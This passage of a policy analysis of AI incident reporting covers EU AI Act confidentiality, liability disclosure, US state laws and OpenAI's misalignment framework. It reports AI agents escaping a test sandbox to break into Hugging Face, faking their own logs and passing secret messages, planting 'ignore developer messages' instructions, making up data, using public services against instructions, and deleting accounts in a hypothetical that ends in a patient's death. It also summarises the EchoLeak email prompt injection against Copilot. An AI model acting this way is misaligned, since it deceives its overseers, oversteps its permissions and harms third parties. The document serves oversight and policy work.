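The second protection is confidentiality. *Article 78* of the EU's AI Act requires the Commission and everyone else involved in applying the Act to protect the information they obtain, including trade secrets and source code. The aim, according to *Recital 167*, is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities. A victim therefore can't simply ask the AI Office for a copy of the report. EU law lets people request Commission documents, but the Commission can refuse in order to protect commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest favours disclosure.

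Article 78 has several gaps:

- It does not prevent authorities from issuing warnings, which may tell victims that an incident occurred.
- It leaves duties to provide information under national criminal law untouched.
- The Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU if they have agreed to keep it confidential.
- It protects what authorities have obtained, and does not clearly cover the provider's own copy.

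The last gap is the most useful to claimants. The AI Office must delete data it no longer needs, but the Code requires the provider to keep its incident records for at least five years.

The third protection, which comes from competition law, limits how far the Commission can make a company incriminate itself. In a case against the chemicals company Solvay, the European Court of Justice (1989) held that the Commission may not force companies to give answers that might admit an infringement it has to prove, although companies have no general right to refuse to give evidence against themselves. They still have to answer factual questions and hand over documents, even incriminating ones, under a rule quoted in an opinion from the European Court of Justice (2015).

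The Court of First Instance's *Mannesmannröhren-Werke AG v Commission of the European Communities* (2001) shows how fine the distinction can be. The Commission suspected a German steel tube maker of fixing prices with its competitors. The court ruled that the Commission could ask for the dates and minutes of their meetings, but could not make the company describe their purpose or what the participants had decided.

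The same principle should apply to fines under the AI Act, because the court based it on the general right of defence. The AI Office could then demand an agent's logs and the names of staff who saw a warning, but could not make the provider explain why it had negligently ignored the warning. A provider therefore has little reason to leave anything out of an incident report, since none of the Code's nine headings requires it to say whether it broke the law.

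Individuals have a stronger right to silence than companies. In *DB v Commissione Nazionale per le Società e la Borsa (Consob)* (2021), an insider dealing case, the Court of Justice of the European Union recognised this right for people whose answers might expose them to criminal liability or to penalties of a criminal nature. eucrim's *CJEU Delivers Landmark Judgment on Right to Silence in Administrative Punitive Proceedings* explains that the narrower rule for companies does not apply to individuals. If a patient died, an engineer who feared prosecution might be able to refuse to answer questions that her employer had to answer.

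None of this helps a company much against a private claimant. In *Otto BV v Postbank NV* (1993), a European Court of Justice case, a mail-order company wanted to question a bank's managers about a new fee before deciding whether to sue. The bank invoked its protection against self-incrimination. The court held that EU law does not require that protection in a purely private dispute, because such a dispute cannot lead to a penalty. But if the managers' answers contained an admission that the European Commission could not have compelled, the Commission could not use it to prove an infringement or to justify opening an investigation.

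### What a court can order the company to disclose

The product liability rules expose a company much more than these protections shield it. Under Article 9 of the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), a claimant who has shown that their claim is plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate, and the court must consider confidentiality and trade secrets. The court can restrict who sees a document, but the directive contains no exception for incident reports.

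Article 10 then makes the claim easier to prove. The court presumes a defect if:

- the defendant fails to disclose relevant evidence it has to disclose;
- the product breaks a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent this kind of damage;
- an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary or reasonably foreseeable use.

Once a defect is established, the court also presumes that it caused the damage if the damage is typical of such a defect. If technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the claimant only has to show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The defendant can rebut any of these presumptions.

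Failing to report an incident would probably not create a presumption in favour of the people the incident harmed, because a report would have come too late to protect them. Someone harmed later by the same fault would have a better argument, but would still have to convince the court that Article 55 of the AI Act is meant to protect individuals, which is as doubtful here as under German fault law.

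Corrective measures can also count against a provider. The European Union treats them like recalls in the directive's preamble. A new safeguard described in a report is therefore some evidence that the old version was unsafe, but a judge would need more evidence to reach that conclusion.

### How a claimant could use a report

In the hospital example, doctors linked a patient's death to the network failure that an agent had caused. Suppose the patient's son wants to sue the provider of the agent's model, and the new directive applies because the provider released the model in January 2027.

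1. He learns that a report exists. The hospital knows about the incident because the provider asked about its patients. The Commission may also confirm a report in public, as it did with OpenAI's in September 2026.
2. He sues and makes his claim plausible, using the hospital's timeline, the doctors' opinion and the IT contractor's account of what the agent did. He does not need the report for this.
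3. He asks the court for specific evidence: the incident report, the agent's logs and the tests of the approval step. The court can order the provider to compile scattered evidence into a new document and to present it in a form he can understand. A request for everything the provider has on agent safety would probably fail, because the directive does not allow non-specific searches.
4. The provider objects that the report is confidential. The court would probably black out trade secrets or limit who may read them, but it has little reason to withhold the whole report. If the provider defied an order, the court would presume a defect.
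5. He uses the contents. The report reveals that the approval step did not cover accounts, and that in 31 earlier sessions an agent had tried to delete such accounts before a person stopped it. Together these make a defect likely, and he does not have to explain how the model works internally.
6. The provider replies that the patient would have died even if doctors had operated on time. It can ask for medical records that the son has. If it persuades the court, the claim fails despite the defect.

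The son might have won with the logs alone, but without the report he might never have known about the 31 sessions or asked for their logs. Much of the extra legal risk from filing comes from plaintiffs using the report to learn which records to request.

The hospital has no claim under the directive, so it would depend on national rules of evidence, which vary widely. Claimants have also tried to use the Commission's own case documents. *Postbank NV v Commission of the European Communities* (1996), a Court of First Instance case, concerned the Commission's decision to let third parties produce its formal charges and hearing minutes in national courts.

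The largest developers face another risk because they are based in the United States. Parties to a civil case there can demand relevant documents from each other before trial, and Article 78 does not bind an American judge. A federal statute also lets people involved in foreign proceedings ask an American court to order a company in its district to hand over evidence. A European claimant could therefore try to obtain a report from OpenAI in San Francisco.

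### How other reporting systems protect those who report

Other systems give companies that report incidents clearer protection. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, includes two protections (European Union, 2022). The "mere act of notification" must not increase a company's liability, and a voluntary notice, including one about a near miss, must not create obligations the company would not otherwise have had. The first protection is much like the Code's statement, except that it is law. Neither protection prevents the contents of a notice from being used in court.

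Germany goes further for data breaches. Under section 43(4) of its Federal Data Protection Act, in a translation published by the consultancy DATUREX, an authority needs the company's consent to use a breach notice against it in proceedings for an administrative fine. The rule does not mention damages claims, so it gives the company little protection if the people whose data leaked sue.

The aviation and health systems in the table are older or more detailed.

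| System | What it protects | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| US Aviation Safety Reporting System | The regulator may not use a report to punish the person who filed it, and waives the penalty if it learns of an inadvertent violation in another way | Accidents, crimes, deliberate acts, lack of competence; for the waiver, a violation in the past five years or a report filed after ten days |
| EU Regulation 376/2014 on aviation | Authorities may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that they know of only through a report, and employers may not punish staff for it | Wilful misconduct, serious disregard of an obvious risk, national criminal law |
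| US Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 | Claimants generally cannot obtain analyses that hospitals prepare for patient safety organisations, or use them as evidence | Medical records, information kept separately, some criminal cases |

The American aviation reporting system began after an airliner crashed into a mountain near Washington in December 1974. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had misunderstood the same approach instructions and narrowly avoided the same mountain, but the warning never reached other airlines. The Federal Aviation Administration collected the reports at first, but few pilots trusted the agency with them. In 1976 NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, took over and began removing names from the reports. NASA has since received about two million reports.

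Denmark provides a more direct comparison. After a 2001 law made reports confidential and protected air traffic controllers from punishment, the number of reports they filed rose from about 15 to more than 900 in a year. The increase cannot be attributed to protection alone, because the same law made it an offence not to report.

The evidence from American hospitals is weaker. The health department's inspector general reported that 59 percent of general hospitals were working with a patient safety organisation by 2019, and that most of those found it valuable. But uncertainty about the limits of the privilege was still a problem 14 years after Congress created it. Courts have also disagreed about whether the privilege covers incident reports that state law requires, and the health department's view is that it does not.

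This evidence should make lawmakers cautious about copying aviation. Both aviation systems address a pilot's fear of losing her licence, but neither rules out damages, which are more likely to worry an AI developer. The patient safety privilege is the closest match because it protects organisations against lawsuits, but it was designed for voluntary analyses, whereas reports under Article 55 are compulsory.

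### What the law should protect

One option is to give reports no more protection than the law gives them now. Companies are already required to report, and victims should not lose evidence because a company included it in a report to the AI Office. This works if companies expect the AI Office to discover what they conceal. In the calculation above, a 20 percent chance of discovery is enough to make companies report when damages are €100 million, but not when they are €1 billion. The incidents at OpenAI also suggest that some events stay hidden for months.

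Another option is to protect only voluntary reports of near misses. Victims would lose little at first, because a near miss harms no one. The AI Act doesn't require companies to report near misses, so without protection they have a strong reason not to. But the protection would not make companies more candid about the serious incidents they must report, and it could hurt later victims. In the hospital example, the 31 earlier sessions were near misses, and they are the best evidence that the provider should have known of the danger.

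The best option is to protect the report but not the facts in it. A claimant could not obtain the report or use it in court, but could still demand the logs, test results and internal messages that existed before the company wrote it. The EU's 2014 directive on damages for competition infringements already takes this approach. National courts may never order disclosure of the statement in which a company confesses to a cartel in return for leniency, but documents that existed anyway remain available. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 likewise keeps reports out of court, along with records that a company created solely to prepare them.

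A company might abuse this protection by putting every awkward finding into the report and nowhere else. The protection should therefore cover only documents written solely for the AI Office. Claimants should still be able to obtain the engineers' investigation, since a careful company would carry one out even without a duty to report. In competition cases, a claimant can ask the judge to check that a protected document is a leniency statement, and the same check would work here.

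The protection should also apply only in private lawsuits. If the AI Office could not use a report when deciding on a fine, a company could escape the fine by reporting its own negligence. Voluntary near-miss reports are different, because companies would probably not file them if they led to fines. The AI Office could agree not to base a fine on such a report unless the company had acted deliberately or ignored an obvious danger, much as the EU does in aviation. It could still investigate the facts and require the company to fix the problem.

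Even this narrow protection would disadvantage victims. The son in the hospital example could still demand the logs of the 31 sessions, but only if he knew to ask for them. If a provider knows its model has harmed people, it should therefore have to give them a short factual account of what happened, which model was involved, whether similar events had occurred before and what records exist. Claimants could use that account in court, which would bring back part of the legal risk that the protection removes. Without the account, though, a patient's family might not learn what the AI Office knows about why the patient died.

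## Choosing which events must be reported

Protecting companies that report incidents is useful only if the law requires them to report the right ones. Lawmakers can require a report when harm has occurred, when a listed kind of event happens (with or without harm), or when something unexpected changes the provider's assessment of a risk.

| Trigger | What it catches | What it misses | What it costs |
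|---|---|---|---|
| Harm that has occurred | Deaths, injuries and damage, whatever the cause | Escapes and attempted attacks that happened to hurt nobody | Few reports, but they come late and invite disputes about causation |
| A listed kind of event | Stolen weights, escapes and break-ins, even without damage | Behaviour that nobody thought of listing | More reports of minor cases, and a list that someone has to keep up to date |
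| A surprise that changes the assessment of risk | New kinds of behaviour, including in research | Dangers the company expected, or says it expected | Hard to enforce, because it depends on the company's own judgement |

Article 3(49) of the AI Act defines a serious incident by harm. The Code adds one listed event, the serious cybersecurity breach. Surprise also matters to some extent under the Code, because a near miss can oblige a signatory to repeat its risk assessment, though not to file an incident report.

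The disputed events at RubyGems show why the choice of trigger matters. The AI Act would not have required a report of a failed break-in, but a rule that listed attempted break-ins would have required one two months before the attack on Hugging Face, provided OpenAI had noticed the attempt.

A list of reportable events would not have covered the German wiki incident, because hardly anyone would have thought to include agents using an abandoned website as a discussion forum. A rule requiring developers to report behaviour they did not expect could have covered it. But under that rule, a developer that predicted its agents would escape would not have to report the escape, so the rule favours developers that expect their models to behave badly.

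Comparing events with the provider's earlier written predictions is one way to make surprise easier to check. Suppose the provider predicts in its model report that one in every 1,000 test runs will result in an escape, and the next 1,000 runs produce five. If the prediction was right and the runs were independent, five or more escapes would occur by chance less than 0.4 percent of the time. The provider would have difficulty defending a claim that its assessment had not changed.

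### What the US state laws require

Three American states have reporting laws for frontier AI: California (SB 53), New York (the RAISE Act) and Illinois (SB 315). All three require developers to report "critical safety incidents", and Arnold and Llerena (2026), in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, note that they define the term identically. Under California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), it covers four categories:

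1. Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring. This must happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behaviour, and in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

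A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model doing one of a few things, such as giving expert help with a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

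The first three categories require harm, so a thief could copy a model's weights without triggering a report in California, whereas a signatory of the EU Code would have five days to report the theft. The deception category does not require harm, and it is easy to overlook. The California Assembly's own briefing paper for an August hearing, *Frontier Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Cybersecurity* (2026), leaves it out, describing the reportable incidents as those resulting in death, bodily injury or more than $1 billion in damage.

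California's law applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold. The state laws differ more in their deadlines than in their definitions. New York and Illinois both set a reporting deadline of 72 hours, according to Wilson Sonsini. In Illinois, the 72 hours start when the developer learns enough for a "reasonable belief" that an incident occurred, according to Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026).

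The start date of the Illinois duty is less clear. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) appears to give 1 January 2028 as the start date for the core requirements, including incident reports. Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* gives that date for the law's annual independent audits.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
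|---|---|---|---|
| Deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Recipient | Governor's Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services | The state's emergency management and homeland security agency, and the attorney general |
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Possibly not until 1 January 2028 |

California and Illinois also require a developer to alert a suitable authority, such as the police, within 24 hours if a critical safety incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury. Members of the public can file reports in both states.

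The penalties are small by EU standards. California's maximum is $1 million, according to the legislative tracker BillTrack50, and New York's is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

The public doesn't know whether California has received any reports, because the law exempts them from public records requests. Under the section reproduced by Counsel Stack, the emergency office must publish anonymised, aggregated information each year from 1 January 2027 about the incidents it has reviewed. The state's official list, California Agency Reports' *Report Section 22757.13 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows no filing so far. The first report may well be very short. Mission Local reported that Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53".

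### Whether the Hugging Face intrusion was reportable

Arnold and Llerena wrote in July 2026 that OpenAI arguably had no duty to report the Hugging Face intrusion under any of these laws. Nobody died or was injured, and the damage was far below $1 billion, so only the deception category could apply. Arnold and Llerena divide that category into three elements.

**Deception of the developer.** The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions and tried to pass its test with stolen answers, which may amount to deceiving OpenAI. But they may simply have used every available means to solve the task. When the article appeared, nobody outside the company knew whether the agents had tried to hide their actions.

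**No evaluation designed to elicit the behaviour.** Arnold and Llerena consider this element arguably met. The intrusion began during an evaluation, but OpenAI had designed that evaluation to measure hacking skills in a closed environment, not to provoke an attack on a real company. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes a broader exclusion, reporting that the law "expressly excludes" the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. The narrower reading fits the text better because the exclusion mentions only evaluations designed to elicit "this behavior", meaning the deception.

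**Materially increased catastrophic risk** is the hardest element to satisfy. Better autonomous hacking makes a disaster more likely, but so do most improvements in model capabilities. An intrusion that causes limited financial damage and no injuries is also far less severe than an event that kills 50 people.

Arnold and Llerena's case looks weaker on deception now than it did in July. The evaluator METR reported in late August that the agents had left each other secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local. Faking logs is a fairly clear way to deceive whoever monitors them. The third element is also more arguable than Arnold and Llerena allow, because the definition of catastrophic risk lists autonomous cyberattacks and evading a developer's control, and the agents did both. But the legal test is whether the event demonstrated a higher risk of mass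 casualties or enormous damage, and a reasonable official could conclude that it did not.

About two weeks before METR published its findings, Jonathan Snow of California's emergency office told the August hearing that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that the law is not meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. That is true, but an autonomous attack on another company is not a routine security incident.

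### What a company knows when it has to decide

Arnold and Llerena object more broadly that a company has no duty to report under the deception category until it establishes that a model used deception and that the event demonstrates increased risk. Only an investigation can reveal these things, and reporting is supposed to help governments find them out.

This is a good objection. Every trigger requires some knowledge, but it should be knowledge that staff are likely to have within days. An engineer can see from the logs that an agent connected to another company's server. But experts may disagree for months about whether the connection shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe, and a company that wants to avoid reporting can leave that question open.

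The EU rules have a milder version of this problem, because under the Code a reasonable suspicion is enough to require a report. California's deadline runs from "discovering" a critical safety incident, and the law does not mention suspicion.

Arnold and Llerena propose choosing reportable events by how likely the information is to change the government's or the public's understanding of risk. They suggest including unexpected events, signs of advanced capabilities in fields such as biology and hacking, and failures of safety or security. Loss of control or deception would be enough to require a report, but neither would be necessary. Theft of a model would count even if it caused no harm. They would use the narrow categories in today's laws only for more demanding disclosures.

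OpenAI has proposed a narrower change. In August it asked California to cover conduct by models that could bypass another organisation's security and expose its confidential information, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. This is a listed event that an engineer could recognise early. The change would cover the Hugging Face intrusion and perhaps the alleged attempt at RubyGems, but probably not the German wiki, which had little confidential information to expose.

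Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) recommended in November that California expand incident reporting and gain the power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. In December Bauer-Kahan introduced AB 1, a bill that would lower the threshold for catastrophic risk from 50 deaths or serious injuries to one, according to Lost Coast Outpost's *What Counts as Catastrophic Risk?* (2026). If the other definitions stayed the same, the deception category would also be easier to meet, because an increased risk of a single death would be enough.

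### Near misses and models used in-house

Developers often use their most capable models internally before releasing them, sometimes with fewer safeguards. A reporting requirement that starts at release would therefore miss some of the most informative events. California partly addresses this by requiring large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, to send the emergency office periodic summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The statutory schedule is every three months unless the developer specifies another reasonable one, according to Cal OES's *California Cybersecurity Integration Center* page. Illinois also requires periodic summaries, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

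These summaries have to cover only the assessments a developer makes. Its published safety framework must describe how it assesses internal use, but the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment. Arnold and Llerena warn that a duty of this kind rewards companies for assessing risks less thoroughly or not at all. They also criticise limits in some state laws on sharing what the summaries contain. California's law expressly lets officials pass incident reports to the federal government, but that provision doesn't mention the summaries of internal risk.

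METR has argued that periodic reporting also helps companies by saving time and avoiding the pressure to rush an assessment just before a release. Arnold and Llerena would also let companies anonymise and aggregate their reports, so that a company does not suffer for having looked hard for problems. They think many events, including ones like the Hugging Face intrusion, could have relatively relaxed deadlines.

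That goes too far for events with outside victims. Hugging Face found the intrusion itself, but another company might not, and that company could not change its stolen passwords until somebody warned it. A short notice within days, with the full report later, would give the developer time to contain the problem without leaving victims uninformed. Arnold and Llerena suggest such a notice for cases where a rapid report would interfere with the response.

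The best design probably combines a low-threshold log with a high-threshold alert. Suppose a developer runs 100,000 agent tests in a quarter. Its monitoring flags 1,000 of them. Agents leave the test environment in 40 tests and get into somebody else's systems in two.

| Events in the quarter | What the authority receives |
|---|---|
| 2 intrusions into other organisations' systems | A short alert for each within days, followed by a full report |
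| 38 other escapes | An entry for each in a quarterly log |
| 960 other flagged tests | Totals by type, with the records available on request |

A harm trigger might produce no reports from the same quarter. The list of events that require an alert would need regular revision. Arnold and Llerena would give regulators limited power to revise it, and point out that some kinds of event will become less worth reporting once everyone understands them. Between revisions, a surprise trigger could cover events missing from the list by requiring an alert for any event that contradicts a prediction in the developer's own risk assessment.

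The European Commission could not require such a quarterly log under Article 55 as it stands, because the article refers to serious incidents. It could ask signatories to accept one in a future version of the Code. With this log, the Commission would not have had to ask OpenAI and Anthropic for the number of incidents.

Logs can also be valuable because companies may not recognise a near miss until another company has one. According to the California Assembly's briefing paper, Anthropic reviewed its earlier cybersecurity evaluations after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face intrusion. It only then found three intrusions of its own, which a misconfigured test environment had made possible.

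### OpenAI's voluntary framework

OpenAI published its own reporting rules, *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, on 16 September 2026. They cover misalignment, which Wheatley (2026) explains in *OpenAI unveils new framework for reporting 'AI misalignment'* as goals or actions that diverge from human intentions and values. A case can be reported even if it caused no harm, and OpenAI says it favours disclosure even when it is unsure how significant a case is. This makes the framework the closest existing example of a surprise trigger.

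Fried and Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents*, describe the procedure. Any employee can flag a suspected case, and the safety and alignment teams then put it on one of three tracks:

- If the case is ready for disclosure, OpenAI aims to publish it within six business days.
- If it needs a minor investigation, the target is 12 business days.
- If it needs a larger investigation, which will generally apply to complex cases involving third parties, publication takes longer.

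OpenAI published six cases together with the framework:

- An unreleased model in its Astra family wrote instructions to ignore developer messages into the summaries it makes of its own earlier work. OpenAI found 27 affected summaries.
- During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, models tried to conceal mistakes, invented missing historical data and hid mismatches between versions of a source.
- A model searched public code on GitHub for exposed access keys and tried to use disposable email accounts. When it still could not get the earnings data it needed, it made them up.
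- Models twice uploaded files to public hosting services without asking the user, to obtain citations or image-search results.
- Models used an internal software repository as a message board to exchange answers between training runs that were supposed to be separate.
- Agents working together put a workbook on a public hosting service, although their instructions were to use only local files.

OpenAI says it observed all six cases in the previous six months, but Fried and Sabin date the earliest to October, eleven months before. Both can be true if OpenAI noticed the older cases late, which would be useful to know.

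Probably none of these cases would count as a serious incident under the AI Act, because no listed harm is known to have resulted. OpenAI's framework therefore makes public information that the law does not require companies to report, whereas reports to the AI Office and to California are confidential. Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, told Fried and Sabin that the industry has no common framework with explicit disclosure standards. Constantin pointed out that the EU Code is such a framework for serious incidents, but Chen is right that there is none for misbehaviour of this kind.

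The main criticism is that OpenAI alone decides what to publish. An employee who disagrees with a decision can appeal only to senior leaders. According to a Reuters report that Constantin cites, those leaders had known about the German wiki for weeks and kept it quiet while dealing with Hugging Face. OpenAI's explanation was that the intrusion had security consequences for a third party, while the wiki looked like a research finding. The new framework should cover both. But the most serious events, those involving outsiders, will generally go on the track without a fixed time target. OpenAI may publish an initial notice before its investigation ends, but does not have to.

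Outside investigators have not been a full check on these decisions either. METR and Redwood Research examined the intrusion at OpenAI's invitation, but could examine only 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July. According to Mission Local, they also agreed not to examine how effective the company's safeguards were or how well it had investigated.

A voluntary system also puts candid companies at a disadvantage. In July, KQED could name only OpenAI and Anthropic as developers that had publicly disclosed a containment failure. By late September, Meta and Google had also disclosed cases, so the other companies' earlier silence was not good evidence that their models were safer.

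### The case against a low threshold

Regulators might receive more reports than they can read. Journalists have mentioned tens of thousands of possible cases of problematic behaviour by OpenAI's agents. If one company reported 20,000 cases a year and an official spent an hour on each, reviewing them would take about 12 full-time staff. The AI Office had 38 people working on AI safety in summer 2026.

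That is a strong argument against requiring a full report on every case, but a much weaker one against a log that mostly contains totals. Someone still has to decide which entries deserve attention. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), written for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, lists this sorting of incident information among the choices California still has to make. An authority without the staff to sort entries should start with a short list of alerts.

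A low threshold might also discourage testing. A developer that runs half as many tests will find about half as many escapes and look safer, even though its agents have not changed. Minimum testing requirements reduce this incentive, and in the EU, Article 55 already requires evaluations. Authorities should also compare escapes per test, since the total depends mainly on how much a company tested.

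Defensive filing is the hardest of these problems. If a company can be fined for leaving something out but not for sending too much, its lawyers will tell it to send everything. Partly for this reason, American banks and other financial firms file more than four million reports on suspicious transactions a year, most of little use to investigators. AI developers could likewise bury a report of a dangerous escape among hundreds of reports of trivial ones.

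Matching the penalties to the two levels would reduce over-reporting. A company should risk a fine if it fails to send an alert about a listed event or falsifies its log, but not if it honestly puts a minor event in the wrong category. It would then have little reason to send alerts about trivial cases, though some over-reporting would remain because companies will always be unsure about events near the line between the levels.

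### A near miss and a death under three sets of rules

Suppose a developer has signed the EU Code, falls under California's law and has adopted a framework identical to OpenAI's. The model in both events is on the EU market.

In the near miss, an agent escapes an internal test and tries to log in to a water utility's control system. The login fails only because the password has expired. The harmful event is the hospital case from earlier sections, in which an agent given a vague instruction deletes accounts that the network depends on, and a patient dies after a delayed operation.

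| Rules | The failed login | The patient's death |
|---|---|---|
| EU | No incident report, because no listed harm resulted; a signatory may have to repeat its risk assessment | Report within 10 days, or 2 if the disruption is serious and may be irreversible |
| California | No report, unless the agent deceived the developer and the event demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk | Report within 15 days, but only if the deletion was a loss of control |
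| OpenAI's framework | Probably public disclosure, but with no fixed target because an outsider is involved | Disclosure only if the company regards the deletion as misalignment |

The failed login is arguably the more important warning, because the next password might work. Only the voluntary framework clearly covers it, and the developer could still take months to publish.

The death would clearly be reportable in the EU, but it might not be in California. California's law does not define loss of control, and the developer could argue that its agent stayed under control and applied a badly worded instruction too broadly. The same argument could exclude the death from OpenAI's framework, because an ordinary mistake is not necessarily misalignment. Lowering California's threshold from 50 deaths to one would not necessarily make the death reportable, because a catastrophic risk must also involve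 one of the kinds of conduct the law lists, and an agent that clears out user accounts for an IT contractor may not have engaged in any of them.

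## What a report must contain to be useful

A company can report every event the law covers and still give the authority little to act on. What a report should contain depends on how people will use it. Reports have at least five uses, which require different facts at different times.

| Use | Facts needed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping a continuing harm | Exact model version, whether its agents are still running, what access they still have, whom to call | Within hours or days |
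| Warning others | How the agents got in, traces a victim could find in its own logs, other products built on the model | Within days |
| Finding the cause | Instructions, tools, permissions, logs, safeguards that failed | Within weeks |
| Spotting trends | Standard categories, dates, similar events, how much people use the model | Every few months |
| Judging the provider's safeguards | What the provider had predicted, who noticed the incident and when, tests of the fix | With the final report |

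A useful warning can be very short. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) advised users to replace their access tokens, the digital keys that let programs into an account, and to review recent activity. Users could follow that advice without knowing why the agents had attacked.

A single long form would therefore be too slow for the urgent uses, because a company would need weeks to complete it. The EU's sequence of initial, updated and final reports avoids this problem if the first report contains the facts needed for the first two uses.

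### Where the main proposals differ

The OECD designed its reporting framework for anyone to use, including members of the public. Perset, Aranda and Rispal (2025), in *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents*, started with 88 possible criteria from four existing sources, including a product recall database. They kept ten that appeared in at least three of the sources and added 19 to fill gaps, making 29.

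Only seven of the 29 criteria are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI system's link to the incident, details of the person reporting, supporting material, severity, and type of harm. The date, the country, the developer and the name of the system are optional. That is sensible for a user who doesn't know which model a chatbot runs on. But if a regulator copied only the mandatory criteria, a developer could file a valid report without naming the model or giving a date. Perset and colleagues expect some authorities to make more of the criteria mandatory.

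Dixon and Frase (2025) make a proposal for compulsory reporting in *AI Incidents*, a paper from CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. They include near misses and ask which safeguards were already in place. They also break severity into seven factors, such as how long the harm lasted, whether it can be undone and whether people could opt out of the system's decisions.

Dixon and Frase rely on standard documents for technical information about a system, its model and its training data. Those documents would help an investigator understand the model OpenAI was testing, but they would not show what its agents did on Hugging Face's servers. Because some facts will not be known when a company files its report, Dixon and Frase recommend an independent agency to investigate significant incidents, similar to the one that investigates American plane crashes.

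*Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed recent template. The person reporting marks dates and numbers as known, estimated or unknown, which takes little effort and lets a regulator tell a measured figure from a guess. A reference number links the first report to later ones.

The template's "end date" field can mislead. Sidhu and colleagues criticise other forms for leaving the term undefined, and define it in theirs as the day the system returned to normal. After a break-in, however, the developer may shut its agents down on the first day while stolen passwords remain usable for weeks. A form should have one date for when the behaviour ended and another for when the harm ended.

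Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, studied nine American industries, from nuclear power to pesticides, and focused more on institutions than on the fields in a report. They found that a reporting system can aim at learning or at holding companies responsible, but that few do both, because the two aims call for opposite design choices. The EU's report has to serve both aims, and they conflict most in the section on root causes, where a company has the most to lose by being frank.

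### What investigators need after an agent incident

Most incident forms predate agents that carry out long tasks with software tools. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, adapted methods from aviation and other fields that trace an accident back through a chain of causes. They sort the causes into three groups:

- **System factors** come from how the developer built the agent. They include its training, its standing instructions and its scaffolding, the code that connects the model to its tools.
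- **Contextual factors** are the task, the tools and the information the agent had at the time.
- **Cognitive errors** are visible mistakes in noticing, understanding, deciding or acting. The term does not imply that the agent thinks like a person.

The hospital example from earlier sections involves all three. The approval step that covered files but not accounts was a system factor. The contractor's vague instruction and the agent's permission to delete accounts were contextual factors. The agent made an error of understanding when it treated every account without a recent human login as unused. Each has its own remedy, and a report that covered only the agent's mistake would omit the two that are easiest to fix.

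To find such causes, investigators need a log of all inputs and outputs of the model and the software around it. Ezell and colleagues would have the report include a redacted log, the exact model version, its settings and a description of each tool. The developer would keep the full log, the training records and a history of recent changes for investigators who ask. In severe cases, investigators might also need access to the model to rerun the incident.

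Without such records, outsiders cannot judge whether Microsoft's fix for EchoLeak, a flaw in its office assistant Microsoft 365 Copilot, dealt with the cause. Researchers found that an attacker could hide instructions in an email and make Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Outsiders cannot tell from the public notices whether Copilot mistook the hidden text for its user's request or recognised it as foreign and obeyed it anyway.

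The reasoning recorded in a log does not always match what produced the model's actions. Logs can also contain private data, which is why many companies delete them early. According to Ezell and colleagues, Anthropic kept users' inputs and the model's outputs for 30 days by default in 2025, and for up to two years after a detected breach of its usage policies. The events at RubyGems became public after four months, by which time a 30-day log would be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer where agents do riskier work, such as spending a user's money, which is a better compromise than keeping everything.

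### Testing the forms on the Hugging Face intrusion

Soon after the intrusion, Arnold and Llerena listed what the public still did not know about how concerning the event was, how well prepared OpenAI had been, and how secure its systems were now. The questions about how concerning it was came from the researcher Stephen Casper.

The table compares these questions with the nine headings of the EU template and with the minimum contents of a California report. That report must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies as a critical safety incident, a short plain statement of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model.

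| Question | EU template | California's minimum |
|---|---|---|
| **How concerning was it?** | | |
| How hard was it to escape the test environment? | Partly, under failed safeguards | No |
| What instructions and incentives did the agents have? | Instructions yes, incentives from training not necessarily | No |
| How did the models differ from public versions? | Names the model, but no comparison required | Only whether use was internal |
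| How hard was it to stop? | Partly, under the response | No |
| **How well prepared was the company?** | | |
| How and when did it detect the breach? | No | No |
| Had anything similar happened before? | Yes | No |
| How quickly did it warn those affected? | No | No |
| **How secure are its systems now?** | | |
| When will testing restart, and with what safeguards? | Planned safeguards, but no restart date | No |
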